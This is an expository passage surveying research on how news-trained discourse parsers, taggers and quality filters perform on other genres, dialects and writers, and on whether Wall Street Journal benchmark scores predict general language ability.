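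By the early 2020s, RST parsers were close to human performance on the *Journal*. A leading parser scored 76.5 on spans and 54.8 on relations, while people scored 78.7 and 57.1. Liu and Zeldes (2023), in *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?*, worried that such scores made discourse parsing look ready for any text, so they trained this parser separately on the *Journal* treebank and on GUM, and tested each version on both. GUM then had 12 genres and slightly fewer words than the *Journal* treebank.

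| Training text | Test text | Span | Nuclearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal* | *Journal* | 76.5 | 65.9 |
| *Journal* | GUM, all genres | 65.3 | 49.5 |
| *Journal* | GUM, news only | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| GUM | GUM, all genres | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| GUM | GUM, news only | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| GUM | *Journal* | 72.7 | 57.4 |

The *Journal*-trained parser scored 11 span points lower on GUM than on the *Journal*, and it dropped about half that much even on GUM's news. The GUM-trained parser did better on the *Journal* than on GUM. Liu and Zeldes take this as evidence for training on many genres, but part of the difference exists because the *Journal* is easier to parse. On GUM, the *Journal*-trained parser scored 4.6 points lower than the GUM-trained one, and on the *Journal* the GUM-trained parser scored 3.8 points lower than the *Journal*-trained one. The loss from training on the other corpus is therefore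 nearly the same in both directions, and for nuclearity it is slightly larger for the GUM-trained parser.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that varied training data helps, though the gains were small. Liu and Zeldes made three training sets of almost exactly 5,712 units each. The first came from academic articles, biographies and news, and the second from fiction, interviews and how-to guides. The third drew about half as much from each of the six genres. On six other genres, training on the third set gave relation scores 1.7 points higher on average than training on the other two, and nuclearity scores 1.0 higher. Span scores hardly changed.

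The *Journal*-trained parser was especially poor at finding a text's central unit, the clause on which the rest of the tree depends. It found the central unit in one of the 24 GUM test documents, while the GUM-trained parser found it in nine. A *Journal*-trained parser found it in 84% of *Journal* stories. The inverted pyramid may explain the gap, because a parser trained on news can learn that the main point comes first without learning to recognise it elsewhere.

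### Relations between neighbouring clauses

Liu, Aoyama and colleagues (*GDTB*, 2024) converted GUM's annotation to the rules of the Penn Discourse Treebank and tested a program that names the relation between two given pieces of text. Trained on the *Journal*, it was right 75.7% of the time on the *Journal* but 56.6% on GUM. Trained on GUM, it was right 64.5% of the time on GUM but 44.6% on the *Journal*. GUM's variety therefore did not make up for its size, about a fifth as many words as the *Journal* corpus. A program trained on both corpora came within two percentage points of the best result on each.

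Some relations are rare in newspapers. The link between a question and its answer occurs 146 times in the *Journal* corpus and 465 times in the much smaller GUM. The program trained on the *Journal* correctly identified 88% of these links in the *Journal* and 59% in GUM. Training on both corpora raised the GUM figure to 95%.

### Recent comparisons

In *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser* (October 2025), Chistova trained a parser separately on each of 18 RST treebanks in 11 languages, then tested each version on all 18. The parsers consistently did worse on treebanks they weren't trained on. The version trained on the *Journal* had a span score of 74.9 on the *Journal* but averaged 40.2 across all 18 treebanks. The version trained on GUM scored 66.9 on GUM and averaged only slightly higher than the *Journal* version, at 41.3.

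Genre can't explain most of that fall. The average includes tests of an English-trained parser on Basque and Chinese, and the treebanks define units differently. Chistova also tested the GUM version on GENTLE, an English treebank that follows GUM's rules but contains only unfamiliar genres. The parser's span score was 58.0, a loss of nine points when only the genres changed, compared with about 26 when languages and rules changed too.

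A year later, Gessler and Zeldes (2026), in *Worth Their Weights?*, compared specialised parsers with large language models. Their best full score, starting from raw text, was 55.1 on the *Journal* and 46.5 on GUM. The difference doesn't measure transfer, because each parser had trained on the corpus it was tested on. The two scores also come from different models, a fine-tuned 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 for the *Journal* and a far smaller specialised parser for GUM.

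More importantly, the *Journal* test used 18 relation types and the GUM test 32, so a parser had more ways to be wrong on GUM. The best span scores, which ignore relation types, were 76.7 on the *Journal* and 72.3 on GUM, a gap only about half as large as the one in full scores. But the number of types probably isn't the whole explanation, because when Chistova used a version of GUM with only 15 types, the parser's full score was still lower on GUM (47.4) than on the *Journal* (51.8). Genre is another plausible reason, since GUM includes speech, and most of Gessler and Zeldes' systems did better on GUM's written texts than on its spoken ones.

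Gessler and Zeldes also gave language models worked examples without training them further. DeepSeek V4 Pro's full scores were 28.2 on the *Journal* and 19.4 on GUM, partly because it produced no usable tree for 9 of the 38 *Journal* documents and 14 of the 32 from GUM. They tested only models with downloadable weights so that others could repeat the work. The strongest commercial models might do better.

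### What carried over from news

Some skills that programs learn from news work fairly well on other kinds of text. Liu and Zeldes found that a program trained on the *Journal* to divide text into units scored 94.9 on the *Journal* and 89.9 on GUM. Its error roughly doubled, but it still got most boundaries right. They think it still worked fairly well because unit boundaries depend largely on grammar, which varies less with subject matter than the meaning of a link between units does.

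Words such as *because* and *but* carry over for a similar reason. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a program trained on the *Journal* scored 88% on relations marked by such words in the *Journal*, 68% on GUM overall and 85% on GUM's interviews. Interviews don't resemble news reports, but they often use easy markers such as *when* and *then*. Similarity to news matters more when a reader has to infer the relation, as in *The museum closed early. A pipe had burst*. On such relations, the program got 72% right in GUM's news and 11% in conversation. The test set had only about 30 of these relations per genre, so the figures are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be chance. Over all relations, the program did best on academic articles, which, like news, are edited prose written for strangers.

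Even familiar markers can mislead, because their usual meaning can differ between genres. In the *Journal*, *until* usually concerns time and sets a condition in only about 10% of cases. In a how-to guide, it can set a condition, as in *Don't add salt until the beans are soft*. When Liu and Zeldes removed how-to guides from GUM's training texts, the parser's span score on how-to guides fell by nine points, the largest loss for any genre. Removing news did not lower its score on news, so the parser could learn what it needed to parse news from the other genres.

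## Whose English the corpus contains

A text can differ from the *Journal* in who wrote it as well as in genre. One review of a shop may be by a 25-year-old and another by a 60-year-old, and the two writers may speak different dialects. A system could do worse on one group's writing even within the same genre. Researchers have looked for such differences by gender, age and dialect. Of those described below, only the dialect differences are large.

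### Who wrote the stories

In *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck*, Garimella, Banea and colleagues (2019) searched ProQuest, a newspaper database, for the treebank's 2,499 *Journal* stories to find out who wrote them. They found 1,814, of which 1,006 had a named author. They then looked up each author's first name in two lists, one compiled from Facebook profiles and the other from US baby name records. Both lists gave the same gender for 987 stories, and the researchers looked up the remaining writers online. After dropping stories with joint bylines or without full annotation, they had 886 stories by 96 women and 283 men. The women had written 27% of the sentences.

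These 886 stories make up only 35% of the treebank's stories, and the rest may have a different balance because other people may have written the unsigned editorials and short notices. Agreement between two name lists shows only that a name is conventionally male or female, not that a particular reporter was a man or a woman, and the method has no category for anyone else. Bylines also leave out the editors, who cut and rewrote stories to fit a house style, and don't give the reporter's age, region or dialect.

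### Gender and age

Garimella and colleagues used their labels to train SyntaxNet, a neural tagger and parser, separately on 7,282 sentences by women, the same number by men, and an equal mixture. No reporter's sentences appeared in both the training and test data, so the program couldn't gain from learning one person's habits. The figures are averages over 25 runs, and the parsing figures are the percentage of words linked and labelled correctly.

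| Training text | Tagging, women's text | Tagging, men's text | Parsing, women's text | Parsing, men's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 95.9 | 95.0 | 83.2 | 81.2 |
| Men's | 95.5 | 96.1 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| Equal mixture | 96.0 | 95.5 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

They concluded that women's syntax is "resilient", because programs trained on anyone's text handle it well, and that men were lucky that men wrote most of the *Journal*. The table supports a narrower conclusion. A parser trained only on men's sentences did equally well on both groups, so there is no sign that women's small share of the corpus made their writing harder to parse. The largest difference is a two-point drop on men's sentences when the parser was trained on women's.

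Some of that difference may come from how the researchers balanced the data. They paired each sentence by a woman with one of roughly similar length by a man, starting with the longest, but the men's sentences still averaged 28 tokens and the women's 24. Longer sentences are usually harder to parse, and the men's training set had 15% more words.

Subject matter may explain more of the difference than Garimella and colleagues thought. They discounted it because the men's and women's stories were spread over ten automatically identified topics in much the same way (a correlation of 0.85). But some of the biggest differences were in proper names. On men's sentences, the tagger trained on men's text got 95.3% of proper names right, and the one trained on women's text got 90.1%. On women's sentences, the pattern reversed. If about one word in ten is a proper name, this would account for half of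 the one-point gap in overall tagging accuracy on men's sentences. The names in a story depend on the companies a reporter covers, and ten topics are too broad to show that two reporters cover different industries.

The differences by age are just as small. Hovy and Søgaard (2015), in *Tagging performance correlates with author age*, reported that taggers did worse on younger people's writing. On the reviews from that study, Plank's two *Journal*-trained taggers also scored lower for writers under 35 than for writers over 45, by 0.6 and 1.2 points. The older writers used slightly more words that the taggers had never seen, so unknown words can't explain the gap. Both differences are small beside the ten points that separate either group's reviews from the *Journal*. Plank's result shows that the age gap doesn't depend on the choice of tagger, but because she reused the same reviews, it doesn't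 show that the gap would appear with other writers.

### Who the stories mention

The *Journal* is also skewed in whom its stories mention. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, found more male words, such as *he* and *spokesman*, than female ones in the copy of the treebank that researchers use for language modelling. They didn't publish the totals. They did calculate how strongly each other word leans towards one gender:

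bias(w) = log [P(w | female words nearby) / P(w | male words nearby)]

Bordia and Bowman scored words by how much more likely they were to appear within ten words, on either side, of words for one gender than the other. A score of zero means that a word is equally likely near both. The average score, regardless of which gender a word leaned toward, was 0.83 in the treebank, 0.80 in WikiText-2 and 0.72 in a sample of CNN and *Daily Mail* stories. Bordia and Bowman attribute the treebank's score to its subjects, such as business and politics, which men dominated.

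The ranking is less certain than it looks, because this measure tends to be higher in small corpora and the treebank is less than half the size of WikiText-2. A neutral word that occurs three times near gendered words can't split evenly between them, and even a two-to-one split gives a score of about 0.69. The word lists are also odd, with *wife* among the male words and *husband* among the female ones. The finding that male words outnumber female ones is easier to believe, since most of the executives and officials in 1989 business news were men, whoever wrote the stories.

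Models trained on skewed text may exaggerate the skew, but Bordia and Bowman's recurrent network didn't when trained on the treebank. The text it generated had an average score of 0.74, lower than that of its training text.

### African American English

Many African Americans and some other people speak African American English, a variety with its own grammatical rules. Its features include the habitual *be*, as in *He be driving*, and the omission of *is*, as in *He at home*. These features seldom appear in edited newspapers, so a tagger trained on the *Journal* has little chance to learn them.

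For *Challenges of studying and processing dialects in social media*, Jørgensen, Hovy and Søgaard (2015) collected tweets with spellings that reflect African American pronunciation, such as *brotha*, *skreet* and *nuffin*, and others with the standard spellings of the same words. One annotator tagged 100 sentences of each kind, and the researchers ran three taggers on them.

| Tagger | African American spellings | Standard spellings | Gap |
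|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, trained on news | 61.4% | 74.5% | 13.1 |
| GATE, adapted to Twitter | 79.1% | 83.3% | 4.2 |
| ARK, adapted to Twitter | 77.5% | 77.9% | 0.4 |

All the sentences are tweets, so genre can't explain the 13-point gap. The taggers adapted to Twitter had much smaller gaps, which suggests that most of the 13 points come from the training text and that developers can reduce the gap. ARK had the smallest gap, but GATE was more accurate, even on the African American spellings.

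The test is small, and it measures unusual spelling as much as dialect. The news-trained tagger would presumably also mislabel *skool*. The researchers also did not know who wrote the tweets. Some people use these spellings to quote or mock others, as the researchers estimated for about one in 20 uses of *bafroom*. Even their best geographic and demographic predictors, including the share of African Americans in the nearest large city, explained only 3–5% of the variation in spelling. Some of the errors also depend on annotation choices, such as tagging *witchu* ("with you") as a preposition though it also contains a pronoun.

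A page or tweet may never reach a tagger if a language identification program doesn't recognise it as English. Blodgett and O'Connor reported in 2017 that such programs did worse on African American English in social media. Developers now also use these programs to help choose which web pages to train large language models on.

### Filters for web text

Much of the web is spam, computer code and repeated legal notices, so developers filter it for quality before training a language model. A common filter is a program trained to tell approved reference texts from ordinary web pages. OpenAI's reference texts for GPT-3 were Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a public imitation of the Reddit collection, the most common sources are the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and Reuters. Professional news is thus again part of the standard for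 good text.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School newspapers suit this comparison because they are one kind of publication with writers in very different places, and the researchers could match each school to census data. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from urban, wealthier and better-educated areas.

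Each factor has a small effect. Average scores rose by about one percentage point when home values doubled, or when the share of adults with degrees rose by 17 points. Combined, the estimated effects are larger: a school in a fully urban county, in an area with four times the home values and a 40-point higher share of graduates, would score about 11 points higher than a school in a fully rural one. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The study also describes places, not individual students, so it can't show that a poor student's article scores lower than a rich classmate's.

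The filter's scores depended heavily on subject and style. Opinion pieces about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using *I*, *we* or *you* lowered the score by five points. These pronouns are scarce in news reports, so the filter partly measured how much a student writes like a reporter. It gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, so it did not measure accuracy. Its scores for essays from an English test had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' scores.

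Other filters behave differently. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves. When they kept only the top-scoring 10% of pages, three filters kept 27% to 32% of pages from news and media sites. But nearly all the filters removed more pages by organisations than by individuals, even on the same topic, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. They also found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and its pages' scores, so the pattern among American schools doesn't simply extend to countries.

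Geography mattered more for the programs that check whether a page is in English. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Many of the Asian pages were product listings, but Asian pages still had the lowest scores after the researchers controlled for topic. Some pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but contained many unfamiliar names.

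### Filters and dialect

For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues ran a dialect classifier over 12 large collections of web text. In most of them, it identified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as African American English. In FineWeb-Edu, which its makers filtered strictly for educational content, the share was 0.0009%, or about nine documents in a million. The report on one open model, *Apertus* (2025), lists FineWeb-Edu among its training sources. A study by Gururangan and colleagues compared school locations and didn't measure dialect, although *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) credits them with finding that filters disproportionately reject non-standard varieties of a language.

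Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on documents that the classifier had confidently labelled as African American English or as the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American English documents. Based on their counts, a simpler method, the list of banned words used for a collection called C4, removed 37% of the documents identified as African American English, compared with about 8% of all documents.

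These figures depend on a weak classifier trained on tweets. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found features of the dialect in only 23% of the documents the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The filter test used documents the classifier had labelled with at least 80% confidence, so some filters may have correctly rejected them. The mainstream documents were also about 50% longer on average, and length raised scores in Gururangan and colleagues' test. The study is therefore good evidence that these collections contain very little African American English, but weaker evidence that filters are the reason. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more, because transcripts of everyday conversation are rare online.

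American English in general is clearly more common than British English in the text used to train language models. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted pairs such as *color* and *colour* in six training collections, and the American spelling made up 73–87% of occurrences. It was also more common in all 21 of the post-training data sets they checked. Filters probably aren't the main cause, because the share was similar in Wikipedia and in filtered web pages. American media and technology companies produce much of the English online.

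*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six finished models tested also favoured standard American wording over African American wording, even when the user had written in African American English. Sentence structure triggered this preference more strongly than any other property. Another language model wrote the standard versions, so the preference could partly be for machine-written sentences, although the researchers designed their measure to remove most of that effect.

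### From an accuracy gap to harm

The case that these differences harm people has three steps:

1. A system makes more mistakes on one group's writing.
2. An organisation uses that system when it makes decisions about people.
3. The mistakes change some decisions, so members of the group get worse outcomes.

Suppose a city receives 1,000 urgent complaints from each of two groups, and its software recognises 90% of the first group's as urgent and 80% of the second's. If staff read only the complaints the software marks as urgent, they miss 100 more urgent complaints from the second group than from the first. The gap makes no difference if staff read every complaint.

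Direct evidence supports the accuracy gap, but the size of the gap varies by group. News-trained taggers made many more errors on tweets with African American spellings. Differences by age and gender were about a point or two, and the choice of training text affected accuracy more for men's writing than for women's. Tagging accuracy is also an indirect measure of how well a program serves the public. A program that sorts complaints might recognise *the pipe bussed* from the word *pipe*, even if a tagger did badly on the sentence.

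Organisations use language software. Nayeem and Rafiei cite a 2026 report by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in at least one area of government. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't show how often officials rely on software to interpret what the public writes.

The link to worse outcomes is mostly inference in these studies. Jørgensen and colleagues raised it as a question. Deas and colleagues point to medicine and law, where speakers of African American English already face unequal treatment, and cite studies of medical records and the courts. The cited studies concern how people, not software, treat speakers of the dialect. They make it plausible that misunderstanding a dialect has serious consequences, but they can't show how many decisions a tagger's or chatbot's errors would change.

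A model can also harm people whose language it interprets correctly. Deas and colleagues cite research on models that stereotype speakers of African American English. Such a model might interpret a job applicant's letter correctly and still rate the applicant lower because of the dialect. Raising its accuracy wouldn't fix this, so accuracy scores are a poor guide to this kind of harm.

### Was news ever meant to represent speakers?

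The treebank's builders have a good defence against these criticisms, since nobody offered edited news as a sample of the population. They described their materials as a collection and made no claim to balance, and a parser for newspapers does no injustice to people who tweet by failing on tweets. But this defence doesn't cover a company that trains a tagger on the *Journal* and sells it for analysing customers' messages, because that company has chosen to apply the newspaper's norm to people who never wrote for it.

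The reply is even weaker for web filters, because their designers chose news, books and Wikipedia as the standard for models meant for general use. In their defence, the designers had to remove spam somehow, and these sources are easy to obtain. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable and argue that no corpus is truly general-purpose. They ask developers to document their criteria and to test whose writing a filter removes.

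Adding more dialect text isn't a simple remedy either. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 documents in which they found features of African American English were probably not written by native speakers. Some were advertisements imitating the dialect. Deas and colleagues also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A model may therefore need genuine examples of the dialect to understand these users, even if they don't want it to reply in the dialect.

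## Can a news score stand for language ability in general?

A researcher can accept that the *Journal* is narrow and still defend testing on nothing else, provided that a news score predicts scores on other text. The defence has four premises:

1. When everyone uses the same clean, fixed test, their results are comparable.
2. A system that ranks above another on news will also rank above it elsewhere.
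3. Changes that raise a system's news score also raise its scores on other text.
4. Adaptation or pretraining closes whatever gap remains.

If all four hold, a news score can reasonably stand in for separate scores on reviews, contracts and conversations. Fried and colleagues supported part of this defence, concluding from their parsing tests that better *Journal* results may well continue to help in other domains. But Petrov and McDonald, who ran the 2012 web parsing competition, thought that work on the *Journal* alone "will never completely bridge the gap".

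### Whether a fixed test makes results comparable

Gorman and Bedrick checked how far people can trust rankings on the standard *Journal* split. They chose nine part-of-speech taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had reported the best accuracy of its day. Three wouldn't compile or run. The other six matched their published scores exactly or very closely, and ranked in the same order as before. To that extent the fixed test worked, since anyone with the corpus could repeat the comparison.

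Gorman and Bedrick then divided the sentences at random 20 times, with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, and trained every tagger on each division. They compared taggers next to each other in the ranking with McNemar's test, which uses only the words that one tagger got right and the other got wrong. If two taggers are equally good, each should be right on about half of those words, so a lopsided count is evidence of a real difference. Running 20 tests makes a false positive more likely, so they also required stronger evidence in each test.

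| Taggers compared | Accuracy on the standard split | Random splits in which the second was significantly better | Same, with OntoNotes tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 96.46%, 97.14% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 97.14%, 97.22% | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 97.22%, 97.35% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 97.35%, 97.42% | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 97.42%, 97.74% | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

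Most of the published ranking held on the random splits, except for the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS. On the standard split that lead is statistically significant, at 0.13 points, or about 170 of the 129,654 test tokens. On the random splits it was significant only once, and LAPOS did better in two of them. NLP4J's lead over the Stanford tagger is about half as large on the standard split, yet it held up in 19 random splits. The size of a small lead on the standard split is therefore a poor guide to whether it will hold on other splits.

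Gorman and Bedrick suspect that researchers unconsciously fit their designs to the quirks of a familiar test set. Publication makes this worse, because papers rarely appear unless they report an improvement on the standard split.

Among the sentences on which the six taggers disagreed most, headlines and headline-like sentences were by far the most common. In *Chicken Chains Ruffled By Loss of Customers*, four of the six labelled the first three words as proper names because of the capitals, and only Flair tagged the whole line correctly. Two decades of work on taggers raised accuracy on the standard split by 1.28 points. Some of that gain may come from better handling of headlines, which would be of little use to someone tagging emails.

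Random splits have a weakness too. In the standard split, the word *asbestos* occurs 15 times in a single training story and only once in the test text. Random division by sentence would scatter that story across both sets, so a tagger could learn the word from one half of an article and be tested on it in the other. Gorman and Bedrick think this is why all six taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that both kinds of split give over-optimistic estimates. They found that even deliberately difficult splits often understated the error on new samples of the same kind of text. Szymański and Gorman (2020) instead proposed comparing taggers across two data sets and estimating the probability that one would beat the other or that the two would be practically equivalent.

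A test can also stay reliable after heavy reuse. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, gives a system a paragraph from Wikipedia and a question whose answer is a phrase in the paragraph. Hundreds of teams might have tuned their systems to its test set. Miller, Krauth and colleagues checked for this in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). They followed the original procedure to write new questions about other Wikipedia articles, then ran over 100 submitted systems on them. The new scores differed from the old ones by 1.5 points on average, and the later systems, whose designers had seen the most results, didn't lose more than the early ones.

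The two results are compatible. SQuAD was four years old and its best systems had gained more than 40 points over the first baseline, so small quirks of the test set hardly mattered. *Journal* taggers had been competing over tenths of a point for much longer, and a fixed test can't reliably compare systems whose scores are that close.

### Whether news rankings hold elsewhere

Miller and colleagues' study also offers some of the best evidence that rankings carry over. They wrote three more sets of questions, about *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. SQuAD is drawn from Wikipedia rather than news, but here too one kind of edited text stands in for the rest.

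| Test text | Average drop for systems, in F1 points | Average drop for people | Gain for each extra point on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

F1 here measures how many words a system's answer shares with the reference answer. The human answers came from the researchers, who practised on 500 questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. The systems' scores on each new text lay close to a straight line when plotted against their Wikipedia scores, and the line accounted for 89% to 97% of the variation. A system that was much better on Wikipedia was almost always much better on Amazon reviews.

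But the 100 systems varied very widely in quality. A correlation across such a range is weak evidence about whether the best system on Wikipedia is also the best on reviews, which is the kind of question leaderboards are meant to answer. In the parsing results described earlier, rankings also carried over better when the systems were further apart. Fried and colleagues' four parsers kept their order, except that two with almost identical news scores changed places on some texts. In the 2012 competition, whose entries were closer together, news rank was a less reliable guide, and even the second-best phrase-tree entry on the web came only sixth on the *Journal*.

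The same is true of taggers and older parsers. McClosky, Che and colleagues (2012), in *Stanford's System for Parsing the English Web*, report that their tagger ranked 11th of 12 on the *Journal* but fourth on web text. A table on Zi Lin's website, compiled mostly from published results, compares the Berkeley and Charniak parsers after training on the *Journal*. Berkeley leads 90.0 to 89.7 on news and by somewhat more on biomedical abstracts, but Charniak leads 76.8 to 74.5 on telephone conversations.

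A news ranking is therefore a reasonable way to tell a good system from a bad one, but it is unreliable for choosing between two good ones. After years of competition on the same text, the choice is usually between good systems.

### Whether gains on news carry over

There is stronger evidence that gains on one kind of text carry over to others. In Miller and colleagues' data, systems improved at least as much on the new texts as on Wikipedia, and more on Reddit and Amazon, where they had more room to improve.

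In parsing, a program fitted to news also improved scores on other kinds of text. McClosky and colleagues reported in 2006 on a reranker, a second program that chooses among the 50 analyses a parser ranks as most likely. It used over a million features, with weights fitted to the parser's mistakes on the *Journal*, which could have made many of its corrections useless on other text. On the fiction and general prose of the Brown Corpus, however, it raised the score from 82.9 to 85.2, as much as a reranker fitted to Brown's own trees did. On telephone conversations, the *Journal* reranker raised the score from 74.0 to 75.9.

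So a better news score usually does mean a better system, but it doesn't show how accurate the system is on other text. Fried and colleagues' best parsers lost far more on biomedical abstracts than on Brown, and nobody could have worked out either loss from the *Journal* scores. To stand for general ability, news scores would have to predict accuracy on other text as well as improvements, because people who use a parser want to know how often it will be wrong.

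Wisniewski and Yvon (2019), in *How Bad are PoS Tagger in Cross-Corpora Settings?*, point out that taggers may lose accuracy between corpora because annotators tagged them differently, even if the language itself is no harder. This is a fair objection to some of the treebank comparisons, where a change of annotation rules can lower scores by several points. It applies less to Miller and colleagues, who used the same instructions, interface and recruitment rules for all four texts. The systems they tested still lost 14 points on Reddit, while people lost three.

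### Self-training

The defence's last resort is that other methods can close the remaining gap cheaply. In self-training, a parser learns from its own output. McClosky and colleagues' 2006 version works as follows:

1. Train a parser and a reranker on the *Journal*'s hand-made trees.
2. Run the parser on a large amount of unannotated text and keep its 50 best analyses of each sentence.
3. Let the reranker pick one of the 50.
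4. Add the chosen trees to the *Journal* trees as though people had made them.
5. Train the parser again on the combined set, and keep the old reranker.

A parser can learn from its own guesses for at least two likely reasons. One is that the reranker chooses better trees than the parser would, so the parser learns from a somewhat better system. Another is coverage. If *kettle* never occurs in the *Journal* trees but occurs in many simple sentences that the parser gets right, the parser can learn how the word behaves and use that knowledge in harder sentences. McClosky and colleagues suggest that the extra text fills gaps in what the parser learned from the *Journal*.

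The table shows F1 scores on the Brown test text, with a reranker fitted to the *Journal*.

| Parser's training text | Parser alone | With the reranker |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal* trees | 82.9 | 85.2 |
| *Journal* trees and 2.5 million self-parsed news sentences | 87.1 | 87.8 |
| Brown trees | 86.7 | 88.2 |

The rise from 82.9 to 87.8 cut error by 28% and required no hand-made trees from Brown. The best system built entirely on Brown, with its own reranker, scored 88.4. This improvement supports the defence more than any other result in parsing, though a system trained on a larger Brown treebank would have scored higher than 88.4.

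The unannotated text came from the *Los Angeles Times*. McClosky and colleagues had made the parser better at fiction by giving it more news, so the method wasn't adapting directly to Brown. When they added self-parsed sentences from Brown's training portion, the parser alone improved slightly on development data, but the parser and reranker together fell from 86.6 to 86.1. They couldn't explain this.

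The gains were smaller on the web. For the 2012 competition, the Stanford team self-trained the same type of parser on raw text from the competition's own web genres. With the reranker, its score rose from 79.4 to 81.1 on emails, about an 8% reduction in error, and from 85.4 to 85.6 on blogs, while its *Journal* score fell from 91.2 to 90.9. The team also tried correcting the text first, with 1,057 spelling rules and 151 expansions of abbreviations such as *LOL*. This could hardly have made much difference, because the rules changed under 1% of blog sentences and 9.9% of sentences in the question-and-answer pages, and about half of the changes only capitalised *i*.

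### When nobody knows what text is coming

Plank objects that adaptation methods unrealistically assume that researchers "know the target domain". Researchers usually have some text from the genre they are adapting to, but the developers of a program that reads whatever people send it don't get a sample in advance. The objection applies to the 2012 entries, which could learn from raw text in the test genres, but not to the *Los Angeles Times* experiment, in which the parser's designers used nothing from Brown.

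McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2010), in *Automatic Domain Adaptation for Parsing*, tried to do without the assumption. They built parsers from 1,040 different mixtures of news, fiction, biomedical abstracts, telephone conversations and other text, and measured how each mixture did on six kinds of test text. From these results, a statistical model learned to predict a mixture's score on new text from three clues:

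- how similar the frequencies of the 50 commonest words were
- how many words were unknown
- how evenly the mixture drew on its sources

Given a new text, the program used the mixture with the highest predicted score. The table shows the average F1 over six test texts. The first column of scores is for experiments in which the program had no parsed text from the test genre, and the second is for those in which it did.

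| Training text | Test genre left out | Test genre available |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal* only | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Equal mixture of hand-parsed corpora | 81.4 | 85.4 |
| Equal mixture, with self-parsed text added | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| Mixture chosen for each text | 84.0 | 86.9 |

The equal mixture with self-parsed text, which involved no matching, scored 2.4 points higher than training on the *Journal*, and choosing a mixture for each text added only 0.6 more, so most of the benefit came from variety. When the Stanford team tried the same selection method in 2012 with only one hand-parsed corpus, it did about as well as an equal mixture. Without trees from the test genre, even the program that chose its mixtures well scored about three points lower.

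Pretraining doesn't require knowing the target domain either, but in Fried and colleagues' tests BERT left the relative gap between news and the web almost unchanged. Simpler word representations learned from newswire also helped by similar proportions across domains, cutting error by 7.7% on the *Journal*, 8.2% on Brown and 6.8% on both web text and biomedical abstracts. Pretraining reduces errors everywhere, but it doesn't make a news score a better estimate of scores on other kinds of text.

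### The cost of annotating more genres

The direct solution is to have people annotate other genres. Satoshi Sekine argued for this in 1997, reasoning that text from the same domain helps a parser most. In 2006 McClosky and colleagues called his proposal coherent but far from the majority view, and doubted that anyone would create many significant treebanks for new genres. They were too pessimistic, since the English Web Treebank appeared in 2012 and GUM and others followed.

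Still, nobody can annotate everything. Plank imagines a grid of every language against every domain, with most cells always empty. Petrov and McDonald add that people can't easily list the web's genres or sort pages into them, and that new genres keep appearing, so annotation would be a continuing expense. They think annotators can cover the most common genres and that adaptation will have to handle the rest. The error of the parser trained on GUM's 12 genres still more than doubled on eight unfamiliar ones, which supports their caution.

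Testing a system on a genre takes far less annotation time than training it on one. At the Penn annotators' rate of 750 words an hour, one pass over 1,000 sentences of 20 words takes about 27 hours, a small fraction of the time needed for the parsed *Journal*. Second checks and new guidelines would add to that. A laboratory without the resources to annotate enough court judgments for training can still annotate enough to measure how badly its system does on them.

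### Whether news is good text to learn from

News may be the best text for training a system even if it is a poor test of general language ability, and there is some evidence of this for parsers. In McClosky and colleagues' 2010 experiments, a parser trained on the *Journal* alone averaged 80.6 on the five other kinds of text. The equivalent averages were 78.6 for a parser trained on Brown and 70.8 for one trained on telephone conversations. However, the *Journal* parser had twice as many training sentences as the Brown parser, and one of its five test texts was broadcast news. The Brown parser did slightly better on telephone conversations, 79.0 against 78.5, despite its smaller training set.

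Language models learn from text without parse trees, so researchers can give each genre the same amount of training. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, did this with English web pages that a program had sorted by genre. They trained one 1.71-billion-parameter model on each genre, with up to 100 billion tokens, and another on an unfiltered mixture, repeating text where a genre had too little. They tested every model on nine multiple-choice benchmarks of commonsense reasoning, science and general knowledge.

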